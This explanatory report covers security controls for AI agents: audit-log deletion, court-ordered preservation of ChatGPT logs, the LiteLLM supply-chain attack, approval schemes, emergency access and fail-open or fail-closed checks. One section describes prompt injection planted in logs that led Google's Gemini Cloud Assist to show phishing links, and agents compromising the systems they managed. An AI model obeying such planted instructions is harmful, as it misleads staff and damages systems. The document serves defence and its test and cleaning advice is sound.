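An ordinary deletion would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by computing each entry's hash from a hash of the content instead of the content itself. When the retention period ends, the software wipes the encrypted content, leaves the entry in place and adds a new entry to record the deletion. The chain still passes its check, and an auditor can tell scheduled deletion from tampering.

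Backups may still contain the wiped content. Destroying the encryption key makes every copy unreadable if nobody can recreate the key. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, for example, software can recompute the key for a single entry from the batch's master key, so the owner has to destroy or replace the master key too. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this always satisfies European privacy law, partly because the times and actions left in the log may identify someone.

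### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a retention period. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and ChatGPT's answers are part of the evidence. *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* (Willison, 2025) reports that on 13 May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve potentially relevant output, including temporary chats and API outputs that it had previously kept for 30 days.

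The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and most use of the API, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or API customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI moved the preserved conversations to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

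OpenAI called the order an overreach based on speculation. The order protected evidence that routine deletion would have destroyed, but it also applied to huge numbers of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and may have relied on OpenAI's promise to delete their chats.

OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement with the publishers. It still had to keep the conversations it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep future output from certain agreed accounts (MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025)).

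The publishers had asked for 120 million of the logged conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed handing over only the conversations that a keyword search linked to the publishers' work. The court refused, and a second judge upheld that decision on 5 January 2026. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), the judge thought three safeguards protected users well enough: the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and an existing order restricting how the parties could use the material. Removing identifying details depends on redaction, which is as imperfect here as in any other log.

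In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI replied in August that it had not violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

Preserved conversations can also become public. On 3 December 2026, a judge in a different case ordered the release of ChatGPT's conversations with the person who carried out the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting in Canada. The judge allowed redactions only for advice on attacks and weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case*.

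An organisation that keeps logs should be able to pause deletion for particular customers, dates or incidents. If it can only switch off deletion for everyone, even a narrow court order will make it keep far more than necessary. It should also move the preserved data to a store with fewer readers, and set a date to review whether it still has to keep the data. Never storing the content avoids the problem, but leaves less to investigate when an agent causes harm.

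### Planted text that attacks the log's reader

Logs routinely record text written by strangers, such as the browser name sent with a web request or the username in a failed login. Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021, made this dangerous for software that used Log4j, a very common logging library for Java programs. Log4j treated certain expressions in the text as commands, and one kind could make it fetch code from another computer and run it. An attacker could therefore take over a server by sending it text that it would log. Log4j's maintainers first restricted the feature and then removed it from log messages, which had little need for it.

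AI assistants that read logs have a similar weakness. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how an outsider could plant instructions in a company's logs by sending it a specially written request. When an employee asked Google's assistant to explain the log entry, the assistant also processed the instructions. It might then show the employee a convincing phishing link or misuse other services it was connected to. Google has fixed the problem. According to Hackread's *Google Patches “Gemini Trifecta” Vulnerabilities in Gemini AI Suite*, its changes included stopping Cloud Assist from displaying malicious links and adding several layers of defence against planted instructions.

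Agents that can change systems are at greater risk. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which planted data led agents to compromise the computer systems they managed.

A language model is useful because it follows instructions in text, so engineers can't fix it the way the maintainers fixed Log4j. Engineers can instead limit what the model reads and what it can do afterwards.

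*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that a logging service should record outsiders' text faithfully, and that any model reading the log should treat that text as untrusted. The log should keep the original text because it may be the best evidence of an attack. Software can clean the copy that a model reads by replacing the fields outsiders control with a placeholder such as "browser name, 212 characters", and leaving the time, result and internal IDs. In the experiment with the compromised systems, cleaning that took account of the data's structure blocked the attacks without harming the agents' normal work.

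An assistant that explains logs should have permission to read them, but not to change systems, send messages or open web addresses. Any repair it proposes should go through the same permission checks and approvals as other actions. Its software should display links as plain text.

An assistant that can't take actions can still mislead people. An attacker might plant a note saying that a burst of failed logins was a scheduled test, and the assistant might repeat this to the security team. The team should check such a claim against a record outsiders can't write to, such as the company's calendar of tests.

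Testers can check these defences by planting a harmless instruction in a disposable log, such as a request to end the summary with a particular word. If the word appears in the summary, the planted text influenced the model. If it doesn't, the model may still follow a differently worded instruction, so testers should also confirm that the assistant's credentials don't let it change anything.

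## Limiting administrator power and keeping emergency access

An AI assistant with read-only credentials can't alter a company's systems or logs, but an administrator often can. Suppose one administrator can grant permissions, approve changes and delete log entries. A thief with that administrator's password can:

1. give an agent permission to export the customer database
2. approve the export
3. delete the log entries for both steps.

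A company can have audit logs, approval gates and permission systems and still fail to stop an attacker who controls its administrative tools. In 2014 an attacker took over the administrative tools of Code Spaces, a code-hosting service, and deleted all its data and backups. According to O'Reilly's *The Intersection of Security and Reliability*, this put the company out of business within hours.

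Software can hold as much power as a human administrator. An *AI gateway* is a service through which an organisation routes its calls to AI models. A company that buys models from five suppliers can keep all five access keys in its gateway instead of copying them into every application. It can also set spending limits, revoke access and log requests in one place. But an attacker who breaks into the gateway may get all five keys and the log of everyone's requests.

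### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway with more than 97 million downloads a month. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two infected versions of it on PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python packages. The company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, the security scanner whose maintainers had not fully replaced their stolen credentials. They describe three weaknesses in LiteLLM's build system:

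- The scanning step installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it could pick up an infected one.
- Every step ran in the same environment, so the scanner could reach secrets that only the publishing step needed.
- Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

The maintainers believe the attacker obtained these credentials through the infected scanner. The attacker then appears to have uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

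Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, and they were gone from the site by 16:00. The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to servers, and sent what it found to a web domain with a name like LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains who was at risk:

| How someone used LiteLLM on 24 March | At risk? |
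|---|---|
| Installed or upgraded it from PyPI between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC and received either infected version | Yes |
| Built a container image (a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs) in that period, without specifying a LiteLLM version | Yes |
| Installed other software, such as an agent framework, that downloaded LiteLLM without specifying a version | Yes |
| Ran LiteLLM's official container image, which specifies its versions | No |
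| Used the hosted service, LiteLLM Cloud | No |
| Stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier | No |
| Installed it from the source code on GitHub | No |

The period in the table is longer than 40 minutes, presumably as a precaution. The agent-framework case is the hardest to detect, because a company could be at risk without knowing it used LiteLLM.

CloudSEK, an outside security firm, estimated that the attack exposed more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 automated build pipelines, according to CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations*. CloudSEK warned that these figures describe "reconstructed exposure" and don't prove that the attacker compromised every company or stole every credential.

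Another firm, SOCRadar, found that the stolen records dated from 18:05 UTC on 19 March to 20:09 on 24 March. The earliest came 22 minutes after the attacker released the infected version of Trivy, and more than four days before the infected LiteLLM. SOCRadar concluded that the timing pointed to Trivy, and that 95% of the organisations affected by the LiteLLM attack had already been hit through Trivy. If the same share applied to CloudSEK's 2,500 companies, LiteLLM would have newly exposed only about 125. This figure is rough because the two firms may have counted differently, but attributing all 2,500 to those 40 minutes would be a mistake.

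The accounts also differ on how the malware ran. A security executive told CPO Magazine that both versions ran it every time Python started. LiteLLM says only 1.82.8 contained the file that would do this, and that the malware in 1.82.7 was inside the gateway's server program. The malware may not have run for someone who installed 1.82.7 but never ran the gateway. LiteLLM still advises anyone who installed either version to replace every credential on the machine, which is sensible when nobody can be sure what the malware read.

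LiteLLM released a clean version on 30 March from a rebuilt system that isolates the build steps. It has also been moving to short-lived publishing credentials and signed releases, and plans to wait before adopting new versions of third-party software. Its users can also delay updates. Waiting a day before installing any new package version would have kept a company from installing either infected version, although it would need an exception for urgent security fixes.

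### Dividing an administrator's work

*Separation of duties* means giving different parts of a sensitive process to different people. For the three controls, a company could divide the work like this:

| Duty | Who does it | What they should be unable to do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Granting permissions | Access administrators | Approve their own requests or alter the log |
| Approving changes to production | Engineers who know the system | Grant themselves permissions |
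| Keeping the log | Security or audit staff | Change production, or delete entries early |

A thief with one of these accounts can still do damage, but can't also approve and hide it. A company with four employees can't staff three teams, but it can send its logs to a separate cloud account and give that account's password to someone who doesn't administer production.

The same division limits the damage from a compromised gateway. The gateway can send its log to a store where it can add entries but not delete them. The company can run separate gateways for testing and production, each with its own supplier keys and spending limits, so that one theft doesn't expose everything.

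These rules have to apply to senior staff as well, because a founder's account is at least as useful to a thief as a junior engineer's. In *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, a chapter of Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Adkins, Valchev and colleagues write that nobody should be able to opt out of review because of seniority.

### Temporary access and narrow tools

An administrator doesn't need full power all the time. In *Design for Least Privilege*, another chapter of the book, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend granting access for a limited period, on a schedule (such as during an on-call shift) or on request.

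Five administrators with permanent access together hold 5 × 168 = 840 hours of it a week. If each needs administrator power for only four hours a week, temporary access cuts the total to 20 hours, a reduction of about 98%. A stolen password is then useless most of the time, unless the thief can also request access. The risk falls by less than 98%, because a thief can wait for the administrator's next session.

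Administrators also often have more power than the job needs while they are working. To change a setting on a web server, many of them open a *shell*, a command line that accepts almost any command. Barrett and colleagues recommend replacing it with a small tool for each common job. A tool for updating a web server's configuration could do just three things:

1. Receive the new configuration file.
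2. Check that it makes sense.
3. Restart the server with it.

Someone who steals this tool's credential can't use it to copy the server's data or install another program. The thief could still submit a harmful configuration, so the server should also require a signature from a separate system. Then neither a stolen credential nor a fault in the program that delivers files is enough on its own to change the server.

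Narrow tools also produce better logs. An entry showing that an administrator installed a file with a certain hash describes the whole action, whereas investigators learn almost nothing from an entry showing that the administrator opened a shell. A knowledgeable insider can also evade many programs that record what people type in the shell. Similarly, a "restart the server" tool for an agent is easier to permit, approve and log than a shell in which the agent might run anything.

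Nobody can build a tool for every repair. For unusual work, Barrett and colleagues suggest making administrators connect through a closely monitored intermediate machine. This machine can restrict which servers they reach, block access to the internet and require a colleague to approve each command.

### Multi-party authorization

*Multi-party authorization* requires two or more people to consent to an action. In its simplest form, it requires a second approver. It works best when people approve a specific action, because an approver can judge a request to "delete the test database created on Monday" much more easily than a request to act as administrator for an hour. The requester can also attach a reference to a support case or fault report, which software can check. If an employee asks to see a customer's payment details, the software can confirm that the case is open and belongs to that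 customer. Software can't reliably check a typed reason in this way, because people can type anything.

Approvers must also be able to refuse. An engineer may feel unable to reject a request from a manager who is standing at their desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit some or all approvals. Adkins and colleagues add that reviewers who don't know enough to judge a request should be able to decline it or pass it to someone else.

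### How many of five administrators?

Requiring more approvals makes an attack harder, but it also makes it harder to find enough people in an emergency. Suppose a company has five administrators, and each is reachable with probability 0.8. Each account also has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control. If all these events are independent, the chance that at least k of n people are reachable, where each is reachable with probability p, is:

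P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. The same formula with p = 0.01 gives the chance that an attacker controls at least k accounts.

| Approvals required | Chance of reaching enough administrators | Chance that an attacker controls enough accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.1% |
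| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.001% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.000005% |

Requiring two approvals instead of one makes a successful attack about 50 times less likely, and the company can still act more than 99% of the time. Requiring three would leave it unable to act in about one emergency in 17. Two therefore seems a good default for urgent work. Three may suit actions that can wait until morning, such as permanently deleting an archive.

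Whether administrators can be reached depends on the time of day. If each has a 50% chance of answering at night, the company will reach at least two of them 81% of the time and at least three half the time. A rota that keeps two people on call solves this more cheaply than hiring more administrators.

The figures for attackers depend even more on independence. Administrators usually sign in through the same login system, and an attacker who controls that system may be able to sign in as all five. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of this, in addition to the 1% risk to each account:

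| Approvals required | Separate risks only | With a shared login system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

A third approval now reduces the risk very little, and requiring all five would still leave it at 0.5%. Accounts that share a login system can fail together, as can reviewers who share a blind spot.

Identical computers create the same problem, because an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into all of them. For very risky operations, Google makes the requester confirm the action on a separate, specially secured phone, a method it calls three-factor authorization. A dishonest employee can still confirm their own request, so Barrett and colleagues recommend also requiring a second person's approval.

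The company should also check who can change the list of approvers. An administrator who can add two new accounts to the list, or reset two approvers' passwords, can supply every approval alone. Such changes need as many approvals as the actions those approvers review.

### Google's password manager

Strict controls can also keep out the people who need to repair them. In September 2012, Google's transport team emailed thousands of employees to announce a new WiFi password for the company's buses. So many people looked it up that they overloaded Google's internal password manager, a tool designed for a small group of administrators. The main copy stopped responding, and the backup failed in the same way.

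The service hadn't had an outage in its five years, so the engineer on call in New York had never dealt with one. Restarting the service required a smart card, and Google kept the cards in safes in several offices, but not in New York. A colleague in Australia couldn't open the safe there because its combination was in the password manager, which was down. A colleague in California had memorised the combination to another safe and retrieved a card, but the service still wouldn't start.

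The Australian team then spent an hour drilling its safe open, and got the same error message with its own card. After another hour, the engineers realised they had been inserting the cards the wrong way round. A green light on the reader had misled them.

Each precaution was reasonable by itself, except storing the combination in the password manager, which made the repair depend on the system that needed repair. A single rehearsal could have revealed both this dependency and the confusing card reader.

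### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. During routine maintenance, an engineer issued a command to check the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres, and the command disconnected all of them. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands and should have blocked this one, but Facebook (2021) says a bug stopped it. The company declined to tell Communications of the ACM anything more about the tool, so outsiders don't know what the command or the bug was.

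A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its websites, were designed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. They all lost contact at once, so they all withdrew. Losing the name servers also broke many of the internal tools engineers would normally use to find and fix a fault.

Facebook's separate backup network for reaching its equipment was down too, so it had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them. The equipment inside was also difficult to modify by design. Krebs on Security (2021) relayed a New York Times reporter's account of employees whose badges no longer opened the doors. Facebook didn't mention badges in its own account, but it also reported that getting in took extra time.

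Facebook argued afterwards that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is a fair defence of locked buildings and tamper-resistant equipment, but not of a backup network that fails at the same time as the main one, because such a failure slows the repair without keeping any attacker out. An independent backup could have sped up recovery without weakening security.

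The company regularly rehearsed losing a whole data centre or region, which helped engineers restore power and traffic gradually without causing new crashes. But it had never rehearsed losing the entire network between data centres.

An outage at Google went better. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a faulty configuration change that made nearly all its public services crash repeatedly and took down many internal tools. Some engineers went into secure "panic rooms" with backup access to production, and the backup tools worked. The engineer who had made the change reversed it within five minutes, partly because he or she happened to be watching the company's chat channels. Google still concluded that its engineers needed more practice with the backup tools.

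### Designing emergency access

*Emergency access*, often called break-glass access, is a guarded way to bypass the normal controls when they break. A company needs it if, for example, a bad update makes the permission system lock everyone out, including the people who could reverse the update.

Barrett and colleagues would generally restrict emergency access to the team responsible for keeping the service running. At least two people in different places should be able to use it, in case one is ill or unreachable. Agents shouldn't have it, so nobody should leave an emergency credential in a file that an agent can read, like the token at PocketOS.

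Google limits some of its emergency access to panic rooms, which have extra physical security. A smaller company could keep a hardware key in a safe at each of two sites. Someone at each site must be able to open the safe without using the company's computers.

**What it depends on.** Emergency access is useless if it needs the system that has failed. Designers can list everything a responder would use and find a substitute for each item:

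| Normal system | Possible substitute in an emergency |
|---|---|
| Shared login system | A hardware key registered directly with the equipment |
| Password manager | A sealed paper copy in a safe |
| Company network and name servers | A separate connection and a written list of numerical addresses |
| Company chat | A phone list, or a chat service from another supplier |
| AI assistant or gateway | Written instructions that people can follow themselves |

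Substitutes can have hidden dependencies too. Google warns that many telephone conference lines now run over the internet, so an internet failure could disable both the chat service and those lines.

**How long the credentials last.** Short-lived credentials are normally safer, but they can expire during an outage that prevents anyone from renewing them. If a credential lasts 24 hours and the holder renews it only when it expires, a six-hour outage that starts at a random time has a 25% chance of including the expiry. The holder can avoid this by renewing early. If L is the credential's lifetime, R is the time between renewals and D is the longest outage the company plans for, the credential will always last long enough if:

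L − R ≥ D.

A credential that lasts seven days and is renewed daily always has at least six days left, so people can rely on it, but a thief could use it for up to a week.

Opening the safe that holds the emergency credential, or using the credential, should immediately alert several people, including some outside the team that holds it. The alert and the log entry should go through systems that nobody can switch off with that credential. If those systems are down as well, a second person can join the call and write down each command and its time.

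At Google, a team might review the past week's emergency access at its regular meeting. Colleagues know the work, so they are well placed to notice someone repeatedly opening a system for no good reason. They may also find that people keep using emergency access for the same ordinary job, which means the company should build a normal tool for it. After each use, the team should replace the credential.

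**How often to rehearse.** Google recommends setting a maximum time between exercises for each person, but doesn't give a figure that would suit everyone. A simple calculation can help. Suppose that something silently breaks emergency access once every two years on average, for instance when a colleague changes a lock or replaces a server. If each rehearsal finds and fixes the fault, the access is broken for this share of the time:

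| Rehearsal | Share of the time that emergency access is broken |
|---|---|
| Every year | 21% |
| Every three months | 6% |
| Every month | 2% |

Rehearsing emergency access every three months seems reasonable for most companies, with an extra rehearsal after any change to the login system or network. Each rehearsal should cover the whole procedure, from opening the safe to making a harmless change and undoing it. Google once deliberately blocked access to a test database and found that it couldn't reverse the permission change because nobody had tested the rollback procedure. Engineers took up to an hour to restore access by another method.

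### Is emergency access a weakness?

Attackers can also use any access that bypasses the controls. Google warns against exempting special accounts from revocation, such as those that give senior employees direct access, because attackers will seek them out. Emergency credentials are similar in some ways. They bypass normal checks, they have to last longer than ordinary credentials, and staff may start using them for convenience.

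Whether emergency access is worth the risk depends on how much a lockout costs and how much damage a thief could do with the emergency credential. Suppose a company without emergency access would have one serious lockout every five years, lasting ten hours longer than it would with emergency access. If each extra hour costs $100,000, the average cost is $200,000 a year. If a thief with the credential could cause $50 million of damage, emergency access is worth having only if it adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the annual chance of such a theft.

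If the credential can only repair the login and permission systems, and a thief could do at most $5 million of damage with it, the limit rises to 4 percentage points. Companies should therefore restrict what emergency access can do as well as who can use it. Someone who can repair a permission system can often grant themselves other permissions, but requiring two people and sending an immediate alert help reduce that risk.

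Removing emergency access wouldn't necessarily remove the weakness, because administrators who fear being locked out may keep a private copy of an old password, which nobody monitors or replaces. Adkins and colleagues also point out that an official emergency route makes nervous teams more willing to accept strict controls. The objection to emergency access is strongest when nobody rehearses or reviews it, because the company then carries the risk of theft without knowing whether the access would work when needed.

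## Changing the controls and handling their outages

Emergency access helps people repair a broken control. Until they finish, agents keep sending requests, and the software has to allow them, refuse them or fall back on older rules. An organisation should decide in advance which of these the software will do. It should also change controls carefully, because a policy change set off the Google Cloud outage of June 2025 and a permissions change set off Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

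### How checks lower availability

*Availability* is the share of the time that a service works. If an action has to pass several independent checks and stops when any of them is down, the combined availability is the product of the separate ones, as AWS's *Availability* explains:

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ.

Suppose a login service confirms an agent's identity, a permission system checks its role, and an automated reviewer judges the action. Each works 99.9% of the time.

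| Checks that every action must pass | Combined availability | Interruption per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | about 9 hours |
| 3 | 99.7% | about 26 hours |
| 5 | 99.5% | about 44 hours |

*The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's rule of thumb that anything a service can't work without should have "one additional 9", which means a tenth of the service's permitted downtime. For agents to work 99.9% of the time, each check would need to work 99.99% of the time. The three checks would then use about 2.6 of the 8.8 hours of downtime allowed each year, leaving about six for the agents' own faults. If all three checks read the same database, its outages count only once.

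If a check and its spare copy each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both will be down at once for only about 32 seconds a year. But copies usually run the same software and read the same rules, so one bad rule can crash both.

AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that such calculations give only a rough order of magnitude. The safest conclusion is that fewer dependencies mean fewer interruptions, so an action should go through only the checks it needs. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, file reads, searches and edits inside the working folder never go through the automated reviewer, so they keep working when it is down, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*.

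### Open, closed or on the last valid rules

Treynor and colleagues use doors to illustrate the two basic choices, failing open and failing closed. An exit door that normally needs a badge should fail open in a power cut so that people can leave, while a bank vault should fail closed if its badge reader can't reach the database.

The third choice is to keep using the last valid rules. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and now prefers it where possible. If no older configuration is available, the system fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none.

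An old copy of the rules still contains permissions that administrators have since removed. If they remove 12 a day, evenly spread, a six-hour-old copy will contain about three removed permissions. The software should therefore have an age limit for its copy and fail closed once the copy exceeds it.

Reusing old decisions is riskier than reusing old rules, because nothing checks the new request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance from May, describes an agent that handles support tickets. An attacker compromises a scheduling component the agent uses, and because the agent keeps relying on cached authorisations, the attacker can reach account functions that should have needed a fresh check each time.

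AI products differ in what they do when a check fails. Claude Code has three responses, depending on the fault:

- If the reviewing model is overloaded, the software blocks the action and suggests trying again shortly.
- If the model's answer is unreadable, the software also blocks the action.
- If the conversation is too long for the reviewer, the software asks the user. When no user is present it ends the run, since trying again can't help.

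Microsoft's content filter for AI models on its Azure cloud service fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft says, the request "will still complete without content filtering". The response carries the usual success code, with an error message in one field to show that nothing was filtered. Customers can make this fail closed by discarding any response with that message, but if their software doesn't check the field, they may show people unfiltered text without realising it.

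Failing closed can lead people to turn the check off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. That figure doesn't show that outages were the cause, but a reviewer that often stops work would give people another reason to bypass checks.

### Choosing by type of action

The choice depends on what an hour without the check would cost. Let r be the number of harmful actions the check would stop in an hour, H the harm from each, and S the hourly cost of stopping work. Failing open costs r × H an hour and failing closed costs S, so it is cheaper to fail closed when:

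r × H > S.

Suppose a check would stop one harmful action an hour, and a stoppage costs $2,000 an hour.

| | Each harmful action costs $5,000 | Each harmful action costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | $5,000 an hour | $50 an hour |
| Fail closed | $2,000 an hour | $2,000 an hour |
| Cheaper choice | Closed | Open |

Over nine hours of outage a year, the wrong choice would cost an extra $27,000 in the first case and $17,550 in the second.

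One harmful action an hour is a high rate. If the check stops only one a week, failing closed is cheaper only when each would cost more than 168 × $2,000 = $336,000. Deleting a production database could easily cost that much, but an unwanted calendar entry will not. Comparing average costs also understates the danger of a single loss that would ruin the company, so actions that could cause one should fail closed even if they are very rare.

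The harm a stoppage does per hour isn't constant either. Most work can wait ten minutes with almost no harm, so a check can fail closed at first, and a person can decide what to do if the outage continues.

A company might use these defaults for an outage of its permission system:

| Action | Default during the outage |
|---|---|
| Reading ordinary files, writing drafts | Continue on the last valid rules |
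| Sending routine messages to known recipients | Continue on the last valid rules, up to a fixed number |
| Payments, deletions, new permissions | Stop, and put the request in a queue |
| Stopping an agent or revoking a token | Allow, through a separate route if necessary |

The last row covers the emergency stop. If nobody can stop an agent while the permission system is down, the outage makes the agent more dangerous. The emergency stop needs its own login check, or a stranger could use it to stop everything.

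### When someone causes the outage on purpose

The calculation assumes that harmful actions arrive at the same rate whether or not the check is working. An attacker who can disable the check will attempt as many harmful actions as possible while it is down. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes "sponge attacks", which use up a system's computing power, memory or API calls. If an automated reviewer failed open when a conversation grew too long, anyone who could lengthen the conversation could turn off the reviewer.

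An attacker can make failing open the more expensive choice even for the $50 actions, where it looked much cheaper. If the attacker overloads the check and then sends 500 of these actions an hour, failing open costs $25,000 an hour, while failing closed still costs $2,000. Failing closed lets the attacker stop the company's work, which may have been the aim, but the loss can't exceed the cost of the stoppage. With these figures, failing open costs more once an attacker can send more than 40 harmful actions an hour.

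A cap gives most of the benefit of both choices. If the software allows 20 low-value actions during an outage and then stops, the harm can't exceed 20 × $50 = $1,000. The cap has to cover all agents together, because an attacker with 100 agents would otherwise get 2,000 actions. The company can also make the check harder for one agent to overload, on purpose or by accident, by limiting how many requests each agent may send to it.

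### When the audit log fails

An organisation also has to decide whether agents may keep working when it can't record what they do. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers logging failures in control AU-5. The text, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires the organisation to alert named people within a set time and to decide what else to do, if anything.

The guidance mentions overwriting the oldest records, ceasing to produce records, and shutting the system down. An optional addition, AU-5(4), requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a mode with reduced functions, unless the organisation has another way to keep the log. For an organisation that runs agents, the options compare as follows:

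| Response | What agents can still do | What the organisation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the oldest records | Everything | Evidence of earlier actions |
| Stop recording | Everything | Evidence of new actions |
| Run with reduced functions | For example, read files and write drafts | Some work |
| Shut down | Nothing | All work until someone repairs the log |

NIST doesn't include AU-5(4) in any of its standard sets of controls, even the one for high-impact systems. That seems sensible, since shutting down a hospital's records system to protect its log could do more harm than missing log entries.

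When a log is full, overwriting old entries is acceptable if another system already holds a copy of them. Without a copy, an attacker can erase the evidence by generating new entries. A log that holds ten million entries and receives 1,000 a second replaces all of them in less than three hours. For logs of agent activity, stopping recording is worse than overwriting, because an attacker can fill the log and then act unrecorded.

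Windows has a setting that shuts the computer down if it can't record a security event. Some security certifications require this, but Microsoft's *Audit* says that the setting is off by default. It also says that an attacker can force a shutdown by flooding the log, and that the sudden halt can damage data. After such a shutdown, only administrators can log on until one of them resets the setting, according to Tenable's *Audit*.

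Computers with this setting have also kept running when they should have stopped, and crashed when they should have kept running. On Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2, Microsoft found that computers kept running when the disk holding the log was full, because Windows treated a full disk as a different event from a full log. Microsoft also reported crashes on computers whose administrators had told Windows to archive the log when it filled up. Administrators could not have predicted either result from the settings alone, but they can find out what a computer will do by filling the log on a test machine.

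For most agents, it's probably best to store entries in a second place when the main log fails, and to reduce the agents' functions if that fails too. Another optional addition, AU-5(5), covers such alternate logging. If agents perform 500 actions an hour and each entry takes 4 kilobytes, they produce 2 megabytes an hour, so one gigabyte of temporary storage lasts about 500 hours, or three weeks. A warning when the storage is 80% full would leave about 100 hours for a repair. The agents shouldn't be able to write to this storage directly, because they could then alter the only copy.

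When the temporary storage runs out, the software can let agents read and draft while blocking payments, deletions and permission changes. This depends on detecting that the log has failed, which the tests for missing events are meant to do.

### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

In June 2025, a policy entry with blank fields crashed Service Control, which checks requests to Google Cloud. Ventrata, a company that uses Google Cloud, reproduces Google's full report on its incident page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The report explains how the fault went undetected and why the recovery took so long.

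The faulty code was in a quota check that Google had added on 29 May without a *feature flag*, a setting that turns new code on gradually, starting with internal projects. Google says a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

The outage began at about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June. Google had released the code in stages, but the policy that made it run reached every region within seconds.

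| Time after the outage began | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 minutes | They have found the cause and are preparing to turn off the new check |
| 25 minutes | The switch-off is ready to send out |
| 40 minutes | It has reached every region, and smaller regions are recovering |
| About 1 hour | Google publishes its first notice |
| Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes | The large region us-central-1 recovers fully |

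Google quickly found the cause, and it had built the off switch, which it calls a "red button", into the new code. Larger regions recovered slowly because many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all read from.

The usual remedy is *randomised exponential backoff*. After a failed request, each program waits for a random time before trying again, and the longest possible wait doubles after every failure. Suppose 1,000 programs start together and the database can answer 100 requests a second. If they all retry every second, the database stays overloaded. If the longest wait starts at one second, it reaches 16 seconds after the fifth failure, and even if all 1,000 programs are still retrying, only about 63 requests arrive each second. Service Control lacked this backoff, so Google's engineers had to slow the restart by hand and send some traffic to other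 databases.

Google promised to restructure Service Control so that if one check fails, the service can still answer requests. This is clearly right for quotas, because a customer who exceeds a limit for an hour does little harm compared with a worldwide outage. But according to Google's report, the same group of systems also checks that each request is authorised, and failing open there could give strangers access to customers' data. The report doesn't specify which checks will fail open. Separating the checks would let Google choose for each one, because a single program that performs both can't easily fail open for one and closed for the other.

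Google also promised to copy data around the world in stages, with time to detect problems. That delay conflicts with the need to revoke permissions quickly, so a permission system probably needs two speeds. It can revoke a single token everywhere immediately, but it should roll out a new kind of rule gradually.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare's network stands between websites and their visitors. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model reads a file of *features*, the traits it uses to judge requests. Cloudflare produced a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) describes how a change meant to improve permissions broke this file on 18 November.

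1. Users of one of Cloudflare's databases had always had implicit access to a second set of underlying tables. Cloudflare made that access explicit, so that it could apply limits and permissions to each user more precisely.
2. The program that built the feature file asked the database for a list of columns without specifying which set of tables it meant. It now received columns from both sets, so the file contained duplicates.
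3. The software that read the file had a limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it.

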